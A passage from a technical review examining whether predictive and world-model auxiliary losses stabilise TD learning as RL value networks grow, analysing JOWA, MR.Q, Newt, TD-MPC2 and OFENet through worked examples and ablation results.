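The features shrink to exp(−t(1 − γλ)) of their initial size along a direction in which P has eigenvalue λ. With γ = 0.99 and t = 10, about 90% remains for λ = 1, but only 0.6% for λ = 0.5. Every state has the same feature in the λ = 1 direction, so the differences between states disappear first, and eventually all the features go to zero. Adding heads for other policies or discount factors, however many, does not prevent this.

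If each head has its own random reward function, the features settle at (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a random matrix, instead of at zero. They are still uneven, because this formula multiplies each direction by 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 for λ = 1 and about 2 for λ = 0.5. With γ = 0, each head predicts only an immediate reward, and both factors are 1. This suggests that short-term predictions spread the features more evenly than long-term ones.

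These results assume that the policy and output weights are fixed. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights learn in a small gridworld, the features behaved differently from the theory. Their analysis also covers only tasks that predict values. They left other tasks, which would include predicting observations, to future work. On Atari, adding random rewards to Double DQN generally helped in games where rewards were rare, including Montezuma's Revenge, but learning was unstable in Seaquest.

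*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly conjectures that a latent self-prediction loss, trained jointly with the critic, may help the critic retain information when the reward is uninformative. The loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

If this argument is right, a predictive loss should help wider networks more. TD learning corrects the features along the same few directions whether there are 512 features or 4,096, so a wider network has more directions that get no signal. Researchers could test this by varying how many numbers the network predicts about the next screen, from one to several hundred, at each width. Wider networks should keep benefiting from additional outputs after narrow ones have stopped.

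### Keeping states distinct

Predicting observations can also make a network represent differences between states that it does not need to represent their values. Suppose four states form a one-way loop, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. Leaving state 4 earns a reward of 1, every other reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. The true values of states 1 to 4 are about 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91. A single feature equal to these values, with an output weight of 1, represents them exactly. The TD error is then 0 in every state, so TD learning makes no updates that would add a second feature.

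We can now add a linear head that predicts the next state, written as a list with a 1 for that state and 0s for the other three. From state 4, the correct prediction is (1, 0, 0, 0). With only one feature, the head's predictions for different states must all be multiples of the same list. Its best prediction for state 4 is about (0.33, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30), which is spread over all four states.

The correct answers for the four states have a total squared length of 4, and each independent feature lets the head account for exactly 1 of it. With k independent features, the squared error summed over the states is therefore 4 − k, which is 3 with one feature and 0 with four. The predictive loss keeps pushing up the number of independent features (the rank) after the TD loss has reached zero.

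Higher rank does not mean better control here, because one feature already gives the right values. The pressure also depends on several details:

- A nonlinear head could tell the four values apart and predict the next state perfectly from one feature.
- The head can compensate for uneven features. If each state has its own feature, with sizes of 1,000, 1, 1 and 1, the prediction is still exact, but the first singular value makes up 99.7% of the sum and srank is 1.
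- If every state led to each of the four with equal probability, one constant feature would predict as well as four.

*Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) trained an agent from overhead pictures of its location and found that the benefit of prediction vanished as transitions became more random. With reliable transitions, prediction made the features of different states less similar than TD learning alone did. Negative sampling, which only pushes the features of different states apart, also separated them, but the agent learned more slowly than with prediction. Distinct features therefore seem to explain only part of the gain.

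Latent self-prediction exerts much less of this pressure. In the loop, a feature proportional to the values and scaled to a maximum of 1 has a self-prediction error of about 0.10, while a constant feature has an error of zero. Tang and colleagues prove that the right updates preserve the existing rank, not that they increase it.

Self-prediction can still change which differences the features represent. Tang and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, training moves the features towards the eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. These eigenvectors contain the most information about how states follow one another. The proof requires each transition to be as likely as its reverse, which is not true of a one-way loop. Training may also stop before the features reach the best directions.

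Where those eigenvalues are positive, successive states end up with similar features. Kumar and colleagues warned in *DR3* that large dot products between successive features can destabilise TD learning. In the idealised setting, the feature columns keep constant lengths, so these dot products are bounded. If a TD loss can change the lengths, the dot products may no longer be bounded.

Whether this argument predicts a benefit that grows with network width depends on the environment. In the loop, a network with 4,000 features needs at most four of them, so extra width doesn't help. In a complex game, a small network may have too few features to predict everything, and a larger one could gain more from the predictive loss. A test would measure srank and return at several widths, with and without the predictive loss, and include agents whose rank comes from a singular-value penalty instead.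 If agents with equal srank earn equal returns, distinctness probably explains the benefit. If the predictive agents do better even at equal srank, the predictive loss must help in some other way.

### Limiting how far TD errors move the features

A predictive loss could also act as a restraint. Suppose the features are at the point where prediction works best, and a mistaken TD target pulls them away with a constant gradient of size g. For a small movement x, the total loss changes by roughly

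−g x + ½ β k x²

where k measures how quickly the prediction gets worse. The minimum is at x = g/(βk). With g = 2 and k = 4, the features move by 5 if β is 0.1 and by only 0.5 if β is 1. Without the predictive loss, nothing in this simple model would stop them.

The predictive loss restrains the features only in directions that affect prediction. If the heads can compensate for a change, as they did for the uneven features in the loop, k is 0 and the features can move freely. The loss also resists changes from good and bad TD errors alike, so a large β can hold back useful learning. The values can still diverge through the output weights, as in the two-state example.

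On this account, a predictive loss could help larger networks either more or less than smaller ones. It would help them more if mistaken TD gradients grew with network size, as the jagged Q-values of the largest transformer critics might suggest. But a wider network also has more directions that its predictive heads can ignore or undo, which would weaken the loss's restraint on the network.

Researchers could measure the effect by recording how far the features of a fixed set of states move from one copy of the target network to the next, at several network sizes. They could also replace the predictive loss with a penalty that keeps the features close to their recent values, tuned to allow the same average movement as the predictive loss. If that penalty worked as well, the benefit would come from slower change rather than from learning about the environment. InFeR, which ties extra heads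 to their initial outputs, is similar to this penalty. It helped Rainbow in several games without predicting anything, so some of the gains from predictive losses may have the same cause.

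## What did the JOWA experiment test, and what did it find?

Cheng and colleagues make the most direct claim that predicting the environment stabilises large value networks. They trained a single transformer, JOWA (Jointly-Optimized World-Action model), to play 15 Atari games from recorded data, and they write that its world-model loss "serves as a regularizer" for TD learning in large models. JOWA's scores rose with model size, but planning accounted for much of the rise, and they trained JOWA without the world-model loss only at the smallest size.

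The JOWA paper cites Kumar and colleagues' work on feature rank and Sokar and colleagues' work on dormant neurons as evidence that TD learning becomes less stable in larger networks, but neither study found that larger networks did worse.

### One transformer with four heads

JOWA's tokeniser, a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), first turns each screen into tokens. An encoder compresses the 84 × 84 greyscale screen into 36 vectors, and the tokeniser replaces each vector with the nearest of 2,048 entries in a learned codebook. A decoder then reconstructs the screen from those entries, which trains the encoder and the codebook to keep the visible details.

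The transformer reads eight steps of play at a time. Each step consists of 36 screen tokens and one action token, which makes 296 tokens in all. JOWA adds a learned vector to each token to identify the game. Four heads use the transformer's output:

- one predicts the tokens of the next screen
- one predicts the reward
- one predicts whether the episode ends
- one estimates the Q-value of each action

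The first three heads provide the world-model loss. For each prediction, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the head gave to the correct answer. If p is 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.01 it is 4.6. The full training loss is

L = L_TD + 0.1 L_CQL + 0.1 L_world

where L_CQL is a penalty that discourages high values for unrecorded actions.

Cheng and colleagues train JOWA in two stages. They first train the tokeniser and the world model for 250,000 updates without any TD learning. They then freeze the tokeniser and train the transformer and all four heads together for 1.5 million updates. Because the tokeniser no longer changes, the world-model labels stay fixed during this stage, while the TD targets keep moving. The transformer also starts TD learning with features that already predict the game.

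### Conservative and distributional targets

JOWA's guard against overvalued actions is the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL). In its usual form, it is

L_CQL = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)

where a_data is the recorded action. The first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is large when some other action looks much better than the recorded one. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 3 and 6. If the agent in the data took the second action, the penalty is about 6.07 − 3 = 3.07. If it took the third, the penalty is only 0.07. In the first case, training pushes the value of 6 down and the recorded action's value up.

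JOWA also changes the Q-value head to output probabilities for 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 30, instead of a single number. The Q-value is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities. In this method, called distributional TD learning, each target is also a set of probabilities.

In the first section's worked example, the next state's value was 6 and the target was 6.94. JOWA's possible returns are 0.8 apart, and the two nearest to 6.94 are 6.8 and 7.6. If the target network assigns all its probability to a next return of 6, the new target assigns a probability of 0.825 to 6.8 and 0.175 to 7.6, so its mean is 6.94. The TD loss is again a cross-entropy, so it compares the predicted probabilities with those in the target.

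This design prevents JOWA's values from diverging, with or without a world-model loss, because a weighted average of numbers between −10 and 30 must stay within that range. The world-model loss could still prevent other problems, such as falling rank, plasticity loss or badly ordered actions.

### Scores at three sizes

The data came from DQN agents that other researchers had trained on each game. Cheng and colleagues took two of the five recorded training runs per game and sampled 10% of the transitions, leaving 10 million per game. They trained three models on all 15 games at once:

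| Model | Transformer layers | Width | IQM with planning | IQM without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40M parameters | 4 | 512 | 37.1% | 27.1% |
| 70M parameters | 6 | 768 | 47.6% | 45.1% |
| 150M parameters | 12 | 768 | 78.9% | 50.8% |

All three models used the same learning rates and a batch size of 512. The Q-value head also grew, and the largest model averaged three heads instead of using one. The averaging probably contributed little, since three heads did not help the 40M model in a separate test.

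Cheng and colleagues also trained other agents on the same data. The closest to JOWA were two 200-million-parameter transformers that learn to imitate recorded play, conditioned on how well that play turned out. Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored 49.8% and Elastic Decision Transformer scored 50.2%. A transformer that only copied the recorded actions scored 32.9%. Scaled Q-learning, which trains a large convolutional value network without a world model, scored 42.0% with 80 million parameters.

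JOWA's lead over the imitation agents depends on planning. Without planning, the 150M model scores 50.8%, about the same as Elastic Decision Transformer's 50.2%. The 70M model without planning scores about three points higher than Scaled Q-learning, but the two agents also differ in architecture, so the world-model loss may not be the reason.

Cheng and colleagues report that JOWA had the steepest scaling curve of the three methods they tested at several sizes. The other two were imitation methods, which do not use TD learning. The researchers ran Scaled Q-learning, a TD method, at only one size, so the comparison does not show how a TD-trained transformer would scale without the world-model loss.

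### What planning adds

JOWA's planning uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising imagined futures at each step. With a horizon of two steps and a beam width of K, it works as follows:

1. Take the K actions with the highest Q-values in the current state.
2. Use the world model to predict the reward and next screen for each one.
3. From each predicted screen, imagine the K actions with the highest Q-values there.
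4. Add up the discounted rewards along each path and the discounted value of its final state, and choose the first action of the best path.

Suppose action A has a Q-value of 5.0 and action B has 4.8. An agent without planning takes A. The world model predicts no reward for two steps after A and then a state worth 4.5, for a total of 0.98 × 4.5 = 4.41. After B, it predicts an immediate reward of 1, no second reward and a state worth 4.2, for a total of 1 + 0.98 × 4.2 = 5.12. With planning, the agent takes B.

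Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the planned values. For two steps it comes to

error ≤ (1 + γ) ε_r + (γ L_r + γ² L_Q) ε_s + γ² ε_Q

where ε_r, ε_s and ε_Q bound the errors in predicted rewards, states and Q-values, and L_r and L_Q limit how fast predicted rewards and values change from one state to another. With γ = 0.99, planning reduces the weight of the Q-value error by only 2% and adds the world model's errors. Even with perfect state predictions, the reward error would have to be below 1% of the Q-value error for this bound to favour planning. The bound covers the worst case, however, and planning can help even when the condition fails.

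Planning raised the IQM substantially but unevenly, adding 10.0 points for the 40M model, 2.5 for the 70M model and 28.1 for the 150M model. From the smallest model to the largest, the IQM rose by 41.8 points with planning and 23.7 without it. From 70M to 150M alone, it rose by 31.3 points with planning but only 5.7 without.

Larger models may gain more from planning because they predict the game more accurately. *MHWA* (2026), which introduces a successor to JOWA, provides some evidence for this. It compared how well JOWA models predict frames from their own earlier predictions. Over four such steps, the 70M model's predictions deteriorated much faster than the 150M model's. Better predictions could raise the score through planning even if size had no effect on how steadily the Q-values were learned.

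In seven games where the 150M model did badly without planning, beam search raised its IQM from 3% to 23.7%. Monte Carlo tree search, a more common planning method, reached 13.4%. In Time Pilot, the agent scored 662.5 points without planning and 3,669 with it, while random play earns 3,568. Cheng and colleagues chose these games because the model scored poorly on them, so the results exaggerate the benefit of planning in a typical game. In Carnival, planning slightly lowered the score.

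The gain in Zaxxon also came partly from the scoring rules. The 150M model scored 2,163 and the 70M model 225, but the game has a rare reward of nearly 5,000 points, which the larger model collected in 7 of 16 episodes and the smaller one in 1. When the researchers clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, the larger model still did better, scoring 0.44 against 0.08. The raw scores made this difference look like a sudden jump, which could be mistaken for a new skill.

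### Conflicting figures for the 70M model

The published results for the 70M model are inconsistent. One version of the main results table gives its IQM as 48.5%, negligibly different from the 47.6% in the planning comparison. In another version, the table and the planning comparison both give 47.6%, but the scores listed for the 15 individual games produce an IQM of about 78%, almost identical to the 150M model's 78.9%. The same calculation reproduces the printed IQMs for the 40M and 150M models, so the formula does not explain the discrepancy.

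The mismatch may come from a partial correction. Cheng and colleagues say in a notice in their code repository, *CJReinforce/JOWA*, that some evaluation settings behind the early version of the paper were wrong. Correcting them raised the scores of all the JOWA models and, they say, preserved the scaling trend. On their project page, they now give 84.7% for the 150M model.

If 78% is the corrected figure for the 70M model, increasing the model size to 150M added about 7 points with planning, not 31. The small gain from planning reported for the 70M model would then also be wrong. The comparison without planning may be more reliable, but the notice does not identify which evaluations were affected.

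### Removing parts of the loss

Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by training 40M-parameter models on six of the games for a million updates each. The scores are human-normalised.

| Training | IQM | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | 1.123 | 1.183 |
| No world-model loss | 0.659 | 0.917 |
| No CQL penalty | 0.637 | 0.613 |
| No TD or CQL gradients to the backbone | 0.307 | 0.293 |
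| Squared error instead of distributional TD loss | 0.126 | 0.189 |

Removing the world-model loss lowered the IQM by 41%. Scores fell in only three games: Name This Game (from 12,208 to 4,407), Phoenix (from 4,740 to 2,037) and Space Invaders (from 1,202 to 323). The Carnival score stayed at 5,560, while Assault improved and Centipede rose from 5,019 to 8,146.

Some of the 41% probably comes from losing the ability to plan. Cheng and colleagues normally evaluate JOWA with planning, which is impossible without a trained world model. They summarise this result on their project page by listing "world model for planning" among the components that significantly improved performance. A fairer test of the regularising effect would also have turned planning off in the complete model.

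The results on 15 games, where planning raised the 40M model's IQM by 0.10, or 37%, allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If planning also added 0.10 on the six games, the world-model loss would account for about four fifths of the 0.46 gap. If planning added 37% instead, the complete model would have scored about 0.82 without it, and the loss would account for only about a third of the gap. Either way, the loss appears to help the 40M model, but how much is very uncertain.

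The comparison may also include the effect of pretraining. In the first training stage, the transformer learns only from the world-model loss, so a network without that loss presumably started TD learning with untrained features. Pretrained features could speed up value learning even if keeping the world-model loss during TD learning did nothing for stability. Training a network with the world-model loss in the first stage and dropping it in the second would separate the two effects.

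### Why the other ablations matter

In the run without TD or CQL gradients to the backbone, the transformer learned only to predict the game, and the Q-value head had to use the resulting features. If TD gradients mainly damaged the features, blocking them should have helped. Instead the IQM fell to 0.307, less than half the score of the network with no world-model loss. Ni and colleagues similarly found that joint training worked at least as well as freezing a backbone trained on prediction. Training the backbone only to predict the next screen evidently does not produce features that make the Q-values easy enough to learn.

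The squared-error result shows that a world-model loss is not enough to make learning stable. That network was trained with the world-model loss and the CQL penalty but without the distributional targets, and it scored only 0.126. Cheng and colleagues found that training mainly reduced the CQL penalty, with the network giving extreme values to recorded actions and low values to others. This happened at all three penalty weights they tried (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

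With two actions, the CQL penalty is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the recorded action's value minus the other's. The penalty keeps shrinking as g grows, so minimising it always favours a bigger gap. A distributional head limits the gap to 40 because its values lie between −10 and 30, but a head that outputs a single number has no such limit. The failure may therefore come from the interaction between squared error and CQL, and it does not show that squared error would fail without CQL.

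Removing CQL lowered the IQM slightly more than removing the world-model loss did, and it lowered the mean much more. Without CQL, the agent scored 140 in Phoenix, well below the 761 from random play. This agent was still trained with the world-model loss, so that loss did not make up for losing CQL's protection against overvalued actions. JOWA's performance seems to depend on several stabilising methods at once.

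Two further tests concerned the training data and the inputs:

- **Imagined data:** Cheng and colleagues replaced half of each batch with sequences in which the world model imagined the last four of eight steps. The IQM fell from 1.123 to 0.464. They suggest that prediction errors built up over the imagined steps, or that the loss they used with this data, a relative of CQL called COMBO, made the agent too cautious.
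- **Game labels:** Without the vector that identifies the game, the IQM fell to 0.824.

The result with imagined data shows that a world model can help an agent choose actions and still be a poor source of training data. Planning looks only two steps ahead and does not change the network's weights, whereas errors in imagined training data do. The test took 31 days for one 40M model, so the researchers did not investigate it further.

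### Does the loss help larger networks more?

The ablation used only one model size, so it cannot show whether the world-model loss explains why the larger model does better. If the loss raised the IQM by 0.3 in both the 40M and the 150M model, it would be useful at both sizes but would not explain the difference between them. To support the claim about large models, the benefit would have to be larger at 150M than at 40M. Testing this requires training both sizes with and without the loss, then comparing all four models with planning turned off.

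JOWA's improvement without planning shows that its larger networks did not collapse, unlike the widened transformer critics of Dong and colleagues. Going from 70M to 150M parameters doubled the depth at constant width, and depth caused much of the damage in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiments. But besides its world-model loss, JOWA has distributional targets, CQL, pretraining and data from 15 games, any of which might keep a large network trainable.

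Larger models may also score better because they have the capacity to learn more games, even if TD learning is equally stable at every size. The 40M model trained on six games reached an IQM of 1.123 on them, while the 40M model trained on 15 games reached only about 0.71 on the same six. Part of this difference is because the six-game model received more updates per game, but the 15-game model may also have lacked the capacity for so many games.

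Cheng and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They average each score over 16 episodes, which accounts for variation between games but not between training runs. The episodes may not be fully independent either, because the evaluation didn't use sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous action. Four networks scored exactly 5,560 on Carnival, which suggests that they were playing nearly the same game each time.

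The JOWA paper also reports no measurements of srank, dormant neurons or TD error at any model size. Even if the world-model loss steadies TD learning, the results do not show how. Higher scores could come from features that keep their rank, from slower changes in those features or from a better starting point. Measuring the rank and TD error of the existing 40M networks trained with and without the loss would have been a useful first check.

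Cheng and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train on every Atari game and the complete datasets, which they estimated would take two months.

### A retraining of the 70M model

*MHWA* offers a partial check by retraining JOWA-70M with three random seeds. It used 14 of the 15 games because its source of recorded data left out Berzerk. It also doubled the batch size to 1,024 and halved the number of updates, so the amount of data processed stayed the same. The retrained models had an IQM of 52.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.9% to 60.2%.

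This nearly matches the 53.1% that *MHWA* calculates from a published set of JOWA-70M scores on the same games, and is well below the figure of about 82% that the higher set of scores would give. The retraining therefore supports the lower figure for the 70M model, although differences in batch size or evaluation settings could also have reduced the retrained model's score.

The confidence interval spans 14 points even with three seeds. JOWA's 5.7-point gain from 70M to 150M without planning comes from single runs and could easily be chance. The 18-point gain from 40M to 70M is more likely to be real, but it also needs to be replicated.

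*MHWA*'s own agent shows that changing the architecture can matter as much as doubling the model's size. It keeps JOWA's world-model and TD losses but adds a second, slower transformer that tracks the broader course of the game. The main transformer uses this information to route each token to two of four experts. With 77 million parameters, the agent scored 88.4% (confidence interval 73.6% to 103.1%), compared with a published 83.3% for JOWA-150M on the same games. Given the width of that interval, the two may be equally good.

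One of *MHWA*'s ablations removed a different predictive loss, which trains the slower transformer to predict a token several positions ahead. The researchers blocked gradients from the other losses so that they could not alter this transformer's features. In a 44M version tested on six games, removing the predictive loss lowered the IQM from 0.564 to 0.503. Letting the other gradients through lowered it to 0.533, and doing both lowered it to 0.387. These results suggest that prediction can help more when other losses are also changing the features. However, the blocked gradients came from JOWA's world-model loss as well as from TD learning, so the harm from letting them through may not be due to bootstrapping.

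*MHWA* retrained JOWA at only one size and did not compare it with and without its original world-model loss. The retraining makes the 70M score more credible, but it does not test whether the loss stabilises larger networks.

Size also made little difference when the agents had to learn new games. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned JOWA-150M on five games it had not seen, with 5,000 recorded transitions for each. It reached an IQM of 64.7% of DQN's score, while the same network without pretraining reached 18.1%, so pretraining clearly produced features that were useful in other games. *MHWA* reports 60.3% for JOWA-70M under the same procedure, about four points below the larger network.

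## Do other agents with predictive losses scale better?

Several agents with predictive losses improve as they grow, but it is rarely clear that the loss is the reason. As in the JOWA study, most researchers have tested agents without the loss at only one size or not at all. Some of the agents also plan, which can raise scores by itself.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues' 2026 study of multitask learning avoids the planning problem. They argue that agents with world models succeed mostly because of good features, not planning. Most of their experiments use MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict its own next features, the reward and the end of the episode, but never plans by searching over predicted futures.

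### PPO at four sizes

In the study's most direct test of size, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO, rather than MR.Q, at four network sizes on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a more complex simulated robot. They compared standard PPO with a version that adds predictive losses.

Standard PPO gained little or nothing from larger networks. On HalfCheetah some larger networks did worse than smaller ones, and on Humanoid scores barely changed with size. The version with predictive losses did better at every size and was less sensitive to size. The benefit of the predictive losses may therefore have grown with network size on HalfCheetah, while on Humanoid it could have been about the same at all four sizes.

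Unlike Q-learning, however, PPO learns from experience collected by its current policy, so it largely avoids the off-policy data that helps make TD learning diverge. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also kept large PPO networks stable without a predictive loss.

According to the paper's introduction, removing the predictive objectives greatly reduces performance "even at large model scales". But only the PPO experiment removes them at more than one model size, and the appendices contain no such test for MR.Q.

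### How MR.Q learns its features

MR.Q stands for Model-based Representations for Q-learning. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to work on many kinds of task with the same settings. One encoder turns the observation into features, and another combines these with the action. A linear layer then makes three predictions, and the loss adds up their errors over a short stretch of recorded play:

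L_encoder = Σ_t [ λ_R L_reward + λ_D ‖ẑ_t − z̄_t‖² + λ_T (d̂_t − d_t)² ]

Here ẑ_t is the prediction of the features at step t, and z̄_t is what the target encoder computes from the state the agent actually reached. The number d_t indicates whether the episode ended, and d̂_t is the model's prediction of d_t. L_reward is a cross-entropy over a range of possible rewards. After the first step, the model predicts from its own previous prediction and the next recorded action, so an early mistake affects the later terms.

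The value network takes the combined features as input and learns from multi-step TD targets. In the original MR.Q, the value loss does not train the encoder. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write the total loss as L_TD + λ L_predictive, which would normally mean that both losses train the encoder, so their version may differ.

MR.Q updates its target networks at the same time as the encoder that feeds its value network. Between these updates, the value network's inputs and targets both stay fixed, whereas a target network alone fixes only the targets.

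Fujimoto and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why predictive features should suit value learning. Suppose there is a single feature, the reward is 0.5 times its value, and each step multiplies it by 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards starting from a feature of 1 are

0.5 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 0.5 / 0.28 ≈ 1.79

TD learning looks for a weight w that satisfies w = 0.5 + 0.72w, and the answer is again 1.79. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for any linear model. They also bound the error in the resulting values:

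value error ≤ (ε_r + w_max ε_z) / (1 − γ)

where ε_r and ε_z are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next features, and w_max is the largest weight in the reward predictor or value function. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the prediction errors by 100, so the guarantee is weak unless the predictions are very accurate.

The proof identifies the solution but doesn't show that TD learning reaches it. In the two-state example from the first section, both methods have the solution w = 0, but TD learning moves w away from it.

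MR.Q's predictions are not accurate enough for a linear value function to work well. When Fujimoto and colleagues tried one, the average human-normalised score on Atari fell by 1.35. A value network with several layers can transform features that do not suit it. This might help explain why MR.Q succeeds with separately trained features, while JOWA's score collapsed when its researchers blocked the TD gradients.

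Fujimoto and colleagues also tested MR.Q without its predictive losses, training the encoder on the value loss instead. They used five seeds and one network size.

| Benchmark | Score scale | Change without predictive losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gym (simulated robots) | TD3 = 1 | −0.56 |
| DeepMind Control, state readings | Maximum = 1 | −0.19 |
| DeepMind Control, camera images | Maximum = 1 | −0.07 |
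| Atari | Human = 1 | −0.78 |

The predictive losses helped on all four benchmarks, but only slightly with camera images. Their exact form also mattered, since replacing the cross-entropy reward loss with squared error lowered the Atari score by 0.79, about as much as removing all the predictive losses. A more powerful, nonlinear predictor did not improve results on any benchmark.

### MR.Q and Newt

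Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with Newt, a multitask agent that learns a world model and plans with it. Both agents trained on MMBench, a set of 200 tasks that include controlling robot arms, making robots walk and playing arcade games. A single network handles many tasks, and an encoded language instruction specifies which one to perform. Most runs lasted 10 million steps, a tenth as long as was common in earlier work on such agents.

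MR.Q matched or beat Newt in each of the benchmark's ten domains. When the researchers trained each agent on all 200 tasks together, MR.Q scored 0.11 after 2 million steps and Newt scored 0.08. The lead then shrank to between 5% and 8%, and the final scores were similar, so MR.Q's clearest advantage in this test was faster early learning.

MR.Q also adapted better to 28 new tasks. After 200,000 steps of further training on each, it averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55, though Newt did at least as well on 11 of them.

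In a separate test of model size, MR.Q improved smoothly as it grew, while Newt gained less and was more sensitive to size. Raising the replay ratio also helped MR.Q more than Newt. Both agents learn to predict their next features and rewards, so the comparison cannot show how much predictive losses contribute. Newt's weaker gains suggest that such losses do not guarantee good scaling.

Several other differences could explain the gap. Newt uses its world model to choose actions, so prediction errors can lead directly to bad choices. Its value learning also differs from MR.Q's. To find out whether the predictive loss helps MR.Q scale, the researchers would have needed to repeat the size test without that loss.

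### Rank and dormancy without the encoder

Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with TD3, the method it builds on, to see what the predictive features do inside the network. The TD3 baseline has no encoder, and its actor and critic receive the raw state and the 512 numbers that encode the instruction.

MR.Q scored higher than the baseline in three of four domains and about the same in the fourth. It also had a higher srank. Explaining 95% of the variance in its features took 89 principal components (independent directions of variation) on an extended set of DeepMind Control tasks and 66 on MuJoCo. Without the encoder, these numbers fell to 21 and 15. The baseline's critic also had many more dormant neurons and a higher value loss.

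These differences fit the idea that predictive losses keep capacity in use, but the baseline lacks both the encoder's layers and the losses, so either could be responsible. It would have been better to measure rank and dormancy in Fujimoto and colleagues' test, which kept the encoder and removed only the predictive losses.

The variance figures may also be weak evidence of damage from TD learning. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe the baseline's representation in terms of its raw inputs. If they measured those inputs, the low figures partly reflect the data. The DeepMind Control set has 12 tasks, so with one instruction per task, the 512 numbers that encode the instruction take only 12 different combinations of values. These can vary in at most 11 independent directions, before or after training.

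The baseline also did surprisingly well, matching or beating Newt in all four domains even though Newt had both a predictive loss and planning. Any harm from dormant neurons did not stop the simpler agent from keeping up. The researchers suggest that multitask learning may not strictly need an explicit world model.

### Enlarging TD-MPC

Newt builds on TD-MPC2, whose history provides stronger evidence that a predictive loss is not enough. Its predecessor, TD-MPC, already learned to predict its next features and rewards together with its values. Yet Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) found in *TD-MPC2* that simply enlarging TD-MPC's model and dataset often made it perform worse. Even at its usual size of about a million parameters, its gradients sometimes exploded and learning diverged.

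TD-MPC2 keeps the same three kinds of prediction. For each step of a short recorded sequence, its loss is

20 ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + 0.1 L_reward + 0.1 L_value

where ẑ′ is the prediction of the next features and z′ is the encoder's actual output, held fixed by a stop-gradient. Later steps count for less. The large weight on feature prediction does not mean that it dominates training, because the three losses are on different scales.

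Hansen and colleagues changed several other parts of the agent:

- **Layer normalisation:** They added it throughout the network and switched to a smoother activation function.
- **Bounded features:** A method called SimNorm divides the features into groups of eight and applies a softmax to each group.
- **More value networks:** The standard model has five Q-networks instead of two, with light dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Each TD target uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen networks.
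- **Cross-entropy losses:** The agent predicts probabilities over ranges of rewards and values, so large rewards no longer produce very large errors.

SimNorm limits the size of the encoded features. The features in each group of eight are positive and add up to 1, so their squares add up to between 1/8 and 1. A vector of 512 features has 64 groups, so its length is between about 2.8 and 8. The original TD-MPC did not limit this length. But SimNorm does not bound the hidden features inside the Q-networks, so it does not rule out the co-adaptation that Kumar and colleagues described in *DR3*.

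When Hansen and colleagues removed or replaced individual design choices, performance fell both on difficult single tasks and in a 19-million-parameter multitask agent. They did not report a version without the predictive loss. The comparison with TD-MPC, which also used that loss, shows that the other changes made a large difference, but not whether they would have worked without the loss.

In the main test of model size, TD-MPC2 learned offline from 545 million transitions collected across 80 simulated-robot tasks. Scores range from 0 to 100.

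| Parameters | Encoded features | Q-networks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 128 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 5M | 512 | 5 | 49.5 |
| 19M | 768 | 5 | 57.1 |
| 48M | 768 | 5 | 68.0 |
| 317M | 1,376 | 8 | 70.6 |

The scores rose with each increase in model size, unlike TD-MPC's. Most of the improvement came among the smaller models. Going from 48 to 317 million parameters added only 2.6 points, although Hansen and colleagues say that performance had not levelled off. The number of Q-networks also changed, so the sweep does not isolate the effect of width or depth.

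Part of the gain probably comes from having enough capacity for 80 tasks. Agents trained from scratch on single tasks did about as well with 19 million parameters as with 5 million.

TD-MPC2 also plans, so its score depends on how it plans as well as on its size. In one test, Hansen and colleagues made the 19-million-parameter agent avoid plans whose values were uncertain. Without changing any weights, this raised its score from 56.5 to 62.0, about half the difference between the scores of the 19- and 48-million-parameter models.

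### Wider networks with separately trained features

Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021), in *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to running the test that was missing from the JOWA study. They compared agents with and without predictive features at three network widths, and none of the agents planned.

Ota and colleagues first enlarged plain SAC networks on the Ant task, trying widths from 128 to 2,048 units and depths from one to 16 layers. Wider networks generally did better at almost every depth, but deeper ones did not. On Atari, by contrast, widening one layer harmed DQN and Rainbow. Ota and colleagues attribute the trouble with depth to a sharply curved loss surface and reject vanishing gradients as the cause, whereas Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that gradients collapsed in deep networks.

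The predictive features came from OFENet, a separate network that learns from the loss

L = ‖ W z − s′ ‖²

where z is its features for the current state and action, W is a matrix of weights and s′ is the next state. The features contain many more numbers than the original state. SAC uses them as inputs, but its own losses do not train OFENet.

At 256, 1,024 and 2,048 units, agents with OFENet had higher returns and higher srank than agents without it. This is good evidence that predictive features can help critics of different widths. But when the researchers varied the widths of SAC and OFENet separately, returns levelled off at around 8,000, so there is little reason to think the benefit keeps growing with width.

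Ota and colleagues then ran 64 copies of the environment in parallel, so the agent saw more experience from recent policies for each update. This removed the ceiling, and returns rose steadily as either network became wider. Their complete agent reached 14,021 on Ant, compared with 8,086 for an earlier SAC agent with OFENet and 5,953 for standard SAC. These scores are compared by number of gradient updates, so the agent with parallel environments also had much more experience.

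Removing OFENet from the complete 2,048-unit agent greatly reduced its return. Its return also fell when Ota and colleagues removed the parallel data collection, shrank the networks to 256 units, or removed the dense connections, which pass each layer's output to all later layers. The high score therefore depended on the combination, at least on Ant, the only task on which they ran this ablation.

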